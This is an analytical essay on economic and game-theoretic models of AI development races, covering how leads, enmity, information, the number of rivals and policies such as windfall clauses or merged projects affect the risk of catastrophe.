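In every setting, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the setting. When enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer, as in the two columns on the right. When μ is large, private information is much safer, because a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely. With full information, two strong teams that happen to be close in capability are enough to make the race dangerous. Later models make different assumptions about what rivals can see, and they give different results on when information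 is dangerous.

Private information is also the only condition in which extra teams can make the race safer. They add to the danger when μ is low, but when μ is high they make it less likely that the winner is one of the weak teams that take risks. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give five teams a lower risk than two once μ is above about 3.8. At a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk is already down to about 5% when extra teams start to help, so this result gives little support for crowded races in general.

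The model's best-known lesson, that a small lead makes the leader less careful, applies only if the leader knows or believes that its lead is small. In the private case, a team doesn't know its rivals' capabilities, so it can't adjust its precautions to the size of its lead. It may cut corners when it is far ahead or take every precaution when it is barely ahead. AI companies have partial knowledge of their rivals' capabilities, since they can test only the models that their rivals release.

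Each team in the model also chooses its level of safety only once. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a real laboratory can change its safety effort radically over time, and could invest far more if its leaders came to believe that their current work might cause a catastrophe. The commenter therefore doubted that learning about their own progress makes teams more dangerous.

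The objection is good when the danger is visible in advance and the laboratory has time to respond. It is weaker when a rival is close behind, because a leader that discovers the danger late still has to decide whether to let the rival overtake it. The outcome then depends on whether the rival has also noticed the danger.

### When a narrow win is worth less

Hanson expects the value of coming first to fall as the race tightens, while the model keeps it fixed. In the model, success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, however large the winner's lead. This amounts to holding *G*, the value of coming first, constant in the inequality *p* × *G* > *r* × *L*.

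The model is easy to change so that enmity, *e*, depends on the capability gap between the two best teams. The second team still compares the same two payoffs, so the leader's safety is still Δ/*e*, but *e* is now smaller in a close race. The table shows the leader's safety under three invented rules for how *e* depends on the gap.

| Enmity | Safety with a lead of 0.3 | Safety with a lead of 0.05 |
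|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Twice the lead | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten times the square of the lead | 0.33 | 1 |

If enmity shrinks in proportion to the lead, the size of the lead makes no difference. Hanson's conclusion follows only if enmity shrinks faster than the lead, so that halving the lead more than halves what a team loses by coming second.

For military power, enmity may well shrink that fast. *Against racing to AGI* questions the assumption that some level of AI lets its owner dominate anyone even one level behind. Domination might instead require being at level 30 while rivals are at level 15. A government with a small lead would then gain little from it, and its rivals would have little to fear. The paper illustrates this with a table of payoffs for two countries. To allow for the chance that the first to AGI will not dominate, it lowers the payoff from racing alone until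 that payoff is no better than the one when neither country races. A country then gains nothing by racing if the other does not, so racing is no longer its best choice in every case.

Commercial rewards probably shrink more slowly, since a slightly better product can win a large share of the market if customers switch easily. Companies might therefore be reckless over a lead that governments would be relaxed about.

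In the original model, a leader never gives up safety to win by more, because a wider margin brings no extra benefit. If the margin matters, a leader that nobody can catch may still give up some safety, as Alder did with its eight-month lead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the gap and the prize separately. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The state that is behind sometimes wins by luck. The model also allows a catastrophe to be worse than getting nothing, as it would be for a country that would rather lose the race than see everyone die.

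They find that states are most tempted to race when they are almost evenly matched. If the winner takes the whole prize and luck plays only a small part, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states will both race unless a catastrophe is worse than getting nothing by at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, that threshold falls to about 0.8.

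A large gap makes the leader careful but not its rival. With a gap of 0.3 on the model's scale, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, and it still wins 82% of the time against a rival that races. If the added harm of a catastrophe equals the value of a safe win, the rival races because that is its best chance of catching up. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 3%, compared with 15% when the states are level and both race. This supports the original model's finding that a large lead is safer, although a large lead no longer guarantees safety.

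Their winner's advantage, however, doesn't depend on the gap, so neither state can avoid the race. If being level also reduced the advantage, as Hanson assumes, and brought it below about 0.39, each state would be willing to pause as long as the other did, even if neither thought a catastrophe any worse than getting nothing. Both racing would still be an equilibrium, so they would need some way to trust each other before agreeing to stop.

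### What sharing does to the lead and to enmity

Because the leader's safety depends on both its lead and the enmity between teams, openness can raise or lower it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But sharing discoveries also helps followers catch up. If sharing halves both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety doesn't change. If the leader publishes its best methods while every team still dreads losing as much as before, the lead shrinks and the race gets more dangerous.

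Sharing safety methods has neither drawback. The model defines one unit of capability as the amount a team gives up for complete safety, so a method that reduces this amount makes every lead larger in those units. If the amount halves, a lead of 0.3 becomes 0.6. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can then adopt complete safety instead of a safety level of 0.6. This agrees with Bostrom's view that publishing safety methods is plainly good.

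Developers can also share the prize without sharing any technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the Armstrong model. Under such a clause, companies promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. The winner then keeps less, and the losers value some of what the donations fund, so the difference between winning and losing is smaller.

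The closer the race, the more of the prize companies must pledge to make it completely safe. If enmity is 0.5, and every company pledges half of the prize and values donated money 80% as much as money it keeps, the effective enmity falls to about 0.28. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can now be completely safe, but one that is 0.05 ahead raises its safety level only from 0.1 to 0.18. Making that closer race completely safe would require every company to pledge about 92% of the prize.

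Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from signing the clause when the competition is most dangerous, because they would all benefit from a lower risk of disaster. To persuade companies to join, the drafters could have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Making the winner pay is harder, since a company with such powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

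### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

In the Armstrong model, the leader uses all its spare time on safety because finishing earlier or winning by more brings no reward. Real developers would like to earn money sooner, impress investors or get even further ahead. A large lead gives them time to be careful, but they may use it to pursue these goals instead.

Even a leader concerned only with survival may go ahead if waiting seems more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that wants above all to survive as an independent state would go ahead.

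A longer lead could change that decision. If it reduced the chance of China building AGI first to 5%, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the extra time removed about half of the original danger.

One way to create a larger lead would be to merge all Western AGI projects, a proposal that Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines. A merger would end competition between Western companies, though teams inside the new project might still compete. It might also put the United States further ahead of China by pooling the companies' chips, and a country that is further ahead can more easily slow down later. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce the pressure to race at the most dangerous stage.

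Forethought doubts that the lead would grow. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to hold the American project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. A single American project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. One reader of the note added that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and research priorities, so a badly managed project could fall behind a well-managed one despite having ten times the budget.

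Even if the United States gained a lead, it might not use it for safety. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, politicians would find it harder to stop when it mattered most. In the Armstrong model's terms, a national project might increase both the lead and enmity, and if both doubled, the leader would be no more careful than before.

Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, which a single project would lack. Competing companies examine each other's systems, publish safety work to look more responsible, and can attract customers with more reliable products. Governments can also regulate them. Forethought's best guess was that a single project would be worse overall, mainly because it would concentrate power in a few hands, but it called the question very uncertain.

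The judgement depends a good deal on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note's estimate of that risk was below 10%, lower than many other researchers' estimates. If the risk is higher, a merger's effect on accidents matters more and its effect on who holds power matters less.

One critic compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophic one, the total risk would be about 14% with three projects and 26% with six. This increase comes from the number of rivals rather than how close they are, since it happens even if nobody hurries. A defender of multiple projects replied that one good project can also save the rest, by finding a way to make AI safe or by proving to everyone that the usual methods are dangerous. The defender later wrote that two projects were probably better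 than either one or six.

I find the critic's argument stronger for very powerful AI.

A good project can share its methods only if it finds them in time and is willing to give them to competitors. A single uncontrolled system might do irreversible harm before anyone could use them. The extra attempts are more valuable at lower levels of ability, where developers can recover from mistakes.

Theft could also erase a lead. The same critic supposed that a spy has a 50% chance of breaking into one central project, or a 33% chance of breaking into each of three separate ones, which gives about a 70% chance of getting into at least one of the three. Forethought agreed that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expected China to try harder and perhaps earlier. It also thought the government could help several companies protect themselves.

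Some of the note's proposals would deliberately keep the race close. To stop one project from dominating the others, a government could require that project to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. But this compulsory openness would also limit how much time the leader could spend on precautions.

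### A lead large enough to provoke an attack

A very large lead could also be dangerous because countries can attack each other. The Armstrong model leaves this out, since its teams can compete only by building AI. Katzke and Futerman start from the usual case for an American race to superintelligence, which assumes that the first country to build one will gain a decisive military advantage. To provide that advantage, the system would have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If China or Russia believed it could, they would regard a nearly finished American project as a threat to their survival.

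They might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. All-out nuclear war would be as bad for them as losing the race, but they might hope to keep the conflict limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They identify three conditions under which the leader could avoid a serious risk of attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader might hide its progress, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or the rivals might believe they still had a good enough chance of winning not to risk a war. That requires a close race, in which the leader would have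 no time to spare for safety.

A close race is therefore safer in one respect, since a country that expects to keep up has less reason to attack. But it also takes away the time that the leader in the Armstrong model would use for precautions. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because theft of the leader's work keeps rivals close, while preventing it gives them more reason to use force. Publishing the work would reassure rivals without any theft, but it would shrink the lead just as much.

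How much this matters depends on whether a rival would attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan makes a conflict more likely.

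*Against racing to AGI* discusses a form of deterrence in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The threat might slow down a leader that took it seriously. But AI progress is hard to observe, and a country might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a much stronger system there.

The argument concerns countries, so it has little bearing on the gap between two companies in the same country. If the best American system is equally strong either way, China has no more reason to attack when one American company is far ahead of the others than when they are all level. The argument also assumes, as the race does, that a lead brings a large advantage. If the advantage is modest, as Hanson expects, the country behind has little reason to cut corners or start a war.

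## Economic models of what more rivals do to each one's speed

When the teams in the Armstrong model know each other's capabilities, extra teams add danger only by shrinking the lead. The view credited to Hanson suggests that numbers have a more direct effect, because each of many competitors has such a small chance of winning that it gains little from extra speed. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, first for patents and recently for AI. Most of their models start the rivals at the same level, so they test the effect of numbers but not of leads.

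### A prize that goes by share of effort

The simplest contest works like a raffle. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort, and nobody gets their effort back. If the prize is *V*, a competitor puts in *x* and its rivals put in *Y* between them, its expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². The competitor therefore adds effort until *V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² equals 1. If all *n* competitors are alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes

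*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

Their total effort is *n* times as much, or *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Competitors | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

To see why each competitor puts in less when there are more rivals, suppose the prize is worth 100 and ten competitors each put in 25, the amount each would choose if there were only two. Putting in one more unit would raise a competitor's chance of winning by only 0.36 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.36, which is less than the unit put in, so everyone cuts back.

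If effort stands for speed, this supports the claim about individual incentives. But total effort still rises, from 50 to 90, and the total matters most if each developer's haste adds its own danger. Individual effort matters more if the danger depends on the least careful developer.

The biggest change comes with the second competitor. A lone competitor wins with almost no effort, so the race starts when a second one enters, and each competitor's effort falls only as more join after that. This decline also depends on all competitors choosing their effort at the same time. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), competitors choose in turn, and the combined effort of five to ten of them is worth nearly as much as the prize. When they choose simultaneously, it takes a very large number of competitors to reach that level.

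### Two patent races with opposite results

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms racing to make one discovery. How much each firm spends at the start determines how quickly it is likely to succeed, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Once there are two firms, each additional rival makes every firm spend less, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it.

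*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes the model so that each firm pays a fixed entry cost and then a running cost until any firm makes the discovery. With this change, each additional rival makes every firm spend more.

In Loury's model, a firm spends the same amount whether or not a rival wins. An extra rival makes the firm less likely to win, so the same spending has a lower expected return. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm stops spending once a rival succeeds, so an extra rival lowers the expected cost of spending at a higher rate as well as the expected benefit.

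That still leaves the question of why spending goes up. A firm that makes the discovery today gains the prize but gives up its place in a race it might have won later. If *W* is the value of that place, and *h*′ is how much one more unit of yearly spending raises the firm's rate of discovery, the firm spends up to the point where

(*V* − *W*) × *h*′ = 1

With many rivals, a place in the race is worth little, so the firm has more to gain by winning now.

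The next table applies both rules to the same invented race. The prize is 100, entry costs nothing, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that spends *x* succeeds at a rate of √*x*/10 a year, so a firm that spends 25 takes two years on average to succeed.

| Firms | Loury: one-off spending by each | Loury: average wait for the discovery | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending by each | Lee and Wilde: average wait for the discovery |
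|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 17 months | 12.9 | 17 months |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12 months | 16.7 | 10 months |
| 5 | 7.6 | 9 months | 20.0 | 5 months |
| 10 | 4.3 | 6 months | 22.5 | 3 months |

AI developers have both kinds of cost. They buy data centres in advance, while salaries, electricity and rented chips are running costs. Even a data centre is only partly a cost of Loury's kind, since a company that loses the race can still use it to serve customers. The danger from a developer's careless work also looks more like a running cost if it builds up month by month until the race ends.

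AI companies also release one model after another, whereas both of these races end with a single discovery. The economist James Zolnierek studied firms in a continuous series of patent races and found that each firm did less research when more firms took part. He contrasted this with earlier models of a single race.

Neither classic model can test the effect of a small lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in these models a firm's past research does not affect its current chance of discovery, so no firm can ever pull ahead.

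### When the least careful developer sets the danger

The best formal support for the claim about many competitors is *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by the economist Mattias Polborn (2025). In Polborn's model, developers choose how loosely to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

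If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. A developer with looseness *x* wins with probability *x*<sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the developers. The exponent α sets how much an advantage in looseness raises the chance of winning. When α is 3, a developer twice as loose as a rival is eight times as likely to win. When α is 30, a developer only 10% looser is about 17 times as likely to win.

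A catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth π. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought that losing to the Nazis would be better than taking any chance of destroying the world, which corresponds to π = 0. He later set a limit of about three in a million on the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

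All the developers end up equally lax about safety, even if some value winning much more than others. A developer that is stricter than the most lax one weakens its own position without making anybody safer. The developer that values winning most determines how lax they all become, because it has the strongest reason to relax its standards further.

Polborn found that two developers are the worst case, as long as π is no more than 1. With more rivals, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it, however many others die too.

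He also gives a formula for the risk when danger rises in proportion to looseness, but it ensures only that no developer would gain from a small departure from the common level of looseness. With ten developers, a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, the formula implies a risk of 2.6%. A developer could then double its looseness and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47%, while raising the risk to only 5.2%. That would be worth doing, so the ten would not stay at the common level. The table gives the lowest risk at which no developer wants to loosen its restrictions by any amount, with π still at 0.1.

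| Developers | Risk of catastrophe when α is 3 | Risk of catastrophe when α is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Polborn's conclusion still holds after the correction, although extra rivals help less than his formula implies. The contest's decisiveness, α, matters far more than the number of rivals. If α is high enough, every developer drops all restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. That outcome is always possible, even when α is low, because no developer can reduce the danger alone.

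The comparison also assumes that no newcomer is more eager to win than the most eager developer already in the race. One reckless newcomer, of the kind Bostrom feared, would determine the risk everyone faces.

### Why splitting an industry can raise the risk

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, got the opposite result from a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more dangerous.

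They also found that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but race anyway. In an article by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if the firm puts everything into speed. Moving resources to safety reduces both that chance and the firm's speed in proportion. A firm gains 1 from winning safely, gets nothing if a rival wins safely, and loses 1 in a catastrophe. It discounts the future at 10% a year. In the second column, each firm has enough resources that it would reach AGI in ten years on average if it worked alone at full speed. In the third, each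 has four times those resources.

| Firms | Risk with the basic resources | Risk with four times the resources | What each firm expects from AGI, with the basic resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.6% | +0.15 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.2% | −0.13 |
| 10 | 29.9% | 30.7% | −0.23 |

The critical number of firms is three. With two firms, each has about a 38% chance of winning safely and a 23% chance of suffering a catastrophe, so developing AGI is a good bet for both. With five, each firm's chance of winning safely is below 15% and its chance of suffering a catastrophe is above 27%. A firm that withdrew would give up its chance of winning and still face nearly all of the risk of catastrophe.

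The risk rises with the number of firms because only the winner's safety work affects the outcome. Each of ten firms has about a one-in-ten chance that its own precautions will matter. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, a careless developer endangers everyone whether it wins or not. The risk also rises if the firms split a fixed pool of resources. If five firms share the resources that two had in the second column, the risk is 26.5%, and if ten do, it is 27.7%.

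Extra resources reduce the risk when there are two firms and increase it when there are five. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and wants it soon, which is one motive for hurrying. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so this motive weakens and the firms shift towards safety. With five, each expects to lose from AGI and wants to put it off, which is a motive for going slowly. Extra resources reduce the time they can gain by going slowly, so they shift towards speed. At the critical number of firms, they don't care when AGI arrives, and extra resources have no effect on safety.

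The effect of resources is small in this example, but its change of direction matters for policy. Governments often consider restricting chips to slow AI development. Dziuda suggested that a government might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Her team's model also supports publicly funding a cautious project, since private firms would respond by being more careful.

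However, even two players can end up racing for a prize with negative expected value. Tan found a similar "suicide region" in which competition forces both to deploy as fast as they can, although both expect to lose by it. Tan thinks that well-designed liability could deter them in advance.

### Gan's takeoff with two to five laboratories

In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months when three laboratories race, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Each laboratory chooses what share of its chips to spend on capability research, with safety work fixed at 5%. If a common rule set the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

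The calculation depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, meaning how much danger one more month of delay would remove. Danger here is a monthly rate added up over the takeoff, so it isn't quite the same as the probability of a catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate *r*. A racing laboratory demands much more before it slows down. If *n* laboratories are racing and the prize makes up a fraction *w* of everything they stand to own, each wants at least

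*n* × *r* + κ × (*n* − 1) × *w*

The discount rate is multiplied by *n* because each laboratory bears only one *n*th of the harm that its own speed adds. The rest of the formula reflects the contest, in which a month of delay shifts some of the laboratory's chance of the prize to each rival. With three laboratories, a κ of 0.075 and a *w* of one half, the total is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

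| Case | Share of chips for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with an early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores arrival dates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
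| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making an early arrival half as decisive reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three laboratories does. That fits Hanson's argument that a small advantage for the winner makes rivals push less hard, but not the idea that having many rivals does.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the harm from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

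The order of removal matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second. Its average share is 44%, so the uncounted harm becomes the larger cause.

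These figures describe a scenario and don't predict what laboratories will do. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their chips on capability research, then chose the κ that would make them do so. No κ works if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Below that level of risk, impatience and uncounted harm alone would push laboratories past 50%, without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though Gan expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than that.

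#### Do extra laboratories make each one race harder?

Gan's answer is yes in the main case, which assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are. Each laboratory's research therefore accounts for a third of the total danger when there are three laboratories and a fifth when there are five. This assumption isolates the effect on incentives, but it is an odd description of AI, because another company's arrival doesn't make the existing companies' experiments safer.

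In an alternative version, every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Extra rivals then no longer lead a laboratory to count less of the danger it creates, but they do reduce its chance of winning the prize. The business it would lose in a catastrophe stays the same size. The contest's part of the monthly figure rises from 6.75% with two laboratories to 7.5% with three, then falls to 7.2% with four and 6.75% with five, so each of five laboratories races as hard as each of two.

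Total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five, because each brings its own danger. The raffle follows the same pattern, with individual effort falling while total effort rises.

#### One careful laboratory, or full publication

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's calibration, they slow down only a little. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the common rule's level, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. Rivals might speed up if the prize were small compared with the business they would keep without it. This helps explain why a laboratory might ask for common rules instead of slowing down alone.

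Under ideal conditions, publication could lead laboratories to choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule, however many of them there are. If every laboratory published each capability finding immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and moving faster would no longer improve a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's AI, so in Gan's model each laboratory would have to weigh all the danger it adds.

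Delaying publication or keeping some research private would restore part of the head start. Gan also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read whatever the laboratories publish. The result also depends on the laboratories judging the danger alike. Full publication would remove the incentive to get ahead, but it would also let one laboratory's research advance all the others. If one of three laboratories were overconfident and put 95% of its chips into published research while the others put in none, the average would still be about 32%, over 500 times the 0.06% under the common rule.

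### Who enters, and what a second prize does

The comparisons above mostly take the number of competitors as given. Loury also let firms enter freely, and found that under some conditions more of them join the race than would be best for society. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would enter a winner-take-all race if some are better than others. A team's chance of success is

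*a* × *x*/(*b* + *X*)

where *x* is its own effort, *X* is everyone's total effort, *a* is the highest chance it could ever have, and *b* measures how hard the problem is. Each team tries to make its chance of success as large as possible without expecting to lose money.

Suppose the prize is 100, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 10. A team that pays 1 per unit of effort breaks even if total effort is at most 40. A team that pays 1.25 breaks even only up to 30. The team with the lower cost therefore raises its effort to 40, and the other stays out. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that few teams, perhaps half a dozen, would ever compete seriously for AGI. They pointed out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. That list didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the leaders can change even if there are few of them.

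If several teams are equally good, their total effort is still 40, so two teams would put in 20 each on average and ten would put in 4 each. This goes further than the claim that each team puts in less effort when it has more rivals, because the total doesn't rise at all.

The result depends on what the teams want. If the better team tries to maximise profit, it puts in much less effort, which lets the weaker team compete. In the example, the better team's effort falls to 8 and the weaker team enters with an effort of 22. A profit-seeking leader could therefore face more competition than one that only wants to win.

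Naudé and Dimitri also add a second prize for an AI that is valuable but not dominant, which makes teams try harder. If this prize is worth 30 and a team's chance of winning it is at most 40%, the effort at which the lower-cost team breaks even rises from 40 to 52. They recommend such prizes because they expect more investment to improve the quality of AGI. But their model has no separate choice between speed and safety, so the extra money could equally go into speed. They accept that a second prize would make AGI more likely and public control more urgent.

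A second prize encourages effort if teams must work for it, but discourages effort if the loser gets it automatically. Suppose two competitors in the raffle are playing for 100, and the loser automatically gets 30. Winning is now worth only 70 more than losing, so each puts in 17.5 instead of 25. To slow a race, a government would want something closer to the automatic kind, such as a promise that every developer will share in the benefits of the winner's AGI.

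They also propose taxing the winner, at a higher rate the less friendly its AGI is. In the example, a 50% tax would reduce total effort from 40 to 15, and an 80% tax would keep everyone out of the race. Like liability, the tax fails if a catastrophe leaves nobody to collect it.

### The assumptions that favour Hanson and those that defeat him

In the raffle, the gain from a little extra speed is proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*², which falls from 0.25 with two competitors to 0.09 with ten. Each developer weighs this gain against the harm it expects from its own haste, so whether more competitors make developers more careful also depends on how that expected harm changes.

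If that harm stays the same, the smaller gain makes developers more careful. This is Polborn's case, in which the people in charge fear for their own lives and any developer can ruin everyone. This result also requires that a slightly better AI doesn't win nearly everything and that newcomers are no more reckless than existing developers. Upfront costs, as in Loury's model, work in the same direction.

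If the harm that each developer counts shrinks in proportion to the number of rivals, the comparison becomes *n* times more favourable to speed. It is then proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*, which rises from 0.5 with two developers to 0.9 with ten. The harm counted shrinks this way if only the winner's mistakes matter, if each developer causes a smaller part of a fixed danger, or if each cares only about the profits it would lose, since each of many rivals has less to lose. Running costs that end with the race, as in Lee and Wilde's model, give each developer a further reason to hurry.

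The assumptions that favour Hanson fit an executive who expects to die in a catastrophe better than they fit a company that counts only its own profits. The executive loses as much with ten rivals as with two, while the company has less profit to lose as the market gets more crowded. Even when each developer slows down, having more of them can still increase the total danger, as in Gan's version, where each laboratory poses a fixed danger.

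## Models of rivals who see each other's progress or share knowledge

In the Armstrong model, a small lead makes the leader reckless only if the leader knows about it, so revealing capabilities can itself be dangerous. But in that model the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck and reexamine when rivals are safer not knowing their relative positions.

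### A race with luck in it

In one model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Most of the rules come from Armstrong's model, so each state gives up some capability for safety, and only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster.

The difference is in how performance, which is capability minus safety, turns into victory. A state with performance *k*<sub>1</sub> beats a rival with performance *k*<sub>2</sub> with probability

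*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

where *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. An advantage of 0.2 in performance wins 73% of the time when *m* is 5 and 98% of the time when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody is sure how to build the technology, and high when the technology is a new version of something that already exists. It can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it spent heavily to speed it up.

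Luck matters most when two states are level and know it. Suppose both have chosen safety *s*, and one of them considers giving up a little more. Each small unit it gives up raises its chance of winning by *m*/4 of a unit, and winning is worth enmity × *s* more to it than losing. The price is half a unit, because there is a 50% chance that it will be the winner, whose safety counts. Gain and price balance when

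*s* = 2/(*m* × enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals choose a safety of 0.11 when *m* is 20 and 0.44 when it is 5. When *m* is 2, they take every precaution. A level race is therefore a race to the bottom only if cutting corners reliably wins it. In *information in risky technology races*, a forum post about the model, the same researchers suggest this as a reason why leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety.

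### What rivals learn from disclosure

When rivals disclose their capabilities, some learn that they are far apart and others that they are level. The effects of this knowledge are easiest to see without luck, where the arithmetic is exact. Under secrecy, a state knows only its own capability and chooses a safety of capability/(1 + enmity). Under disclosure, the leader chooses a safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

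| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster under secrecy | Risk of disaster under disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 37% | 0% |
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 37% | 67% |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 37% | 100% |

Secrecy raises the risk in the first row, because the leader takes risks to beat a rival that was never a threat, and lowers it in the last row, because neither state knows how close the race is. If the maximum capability, μ, is 1.44 and every combination of capabilities is equally likely, the two effects cancel almost exactly, and the average risk is about 49% with or without secrecy.

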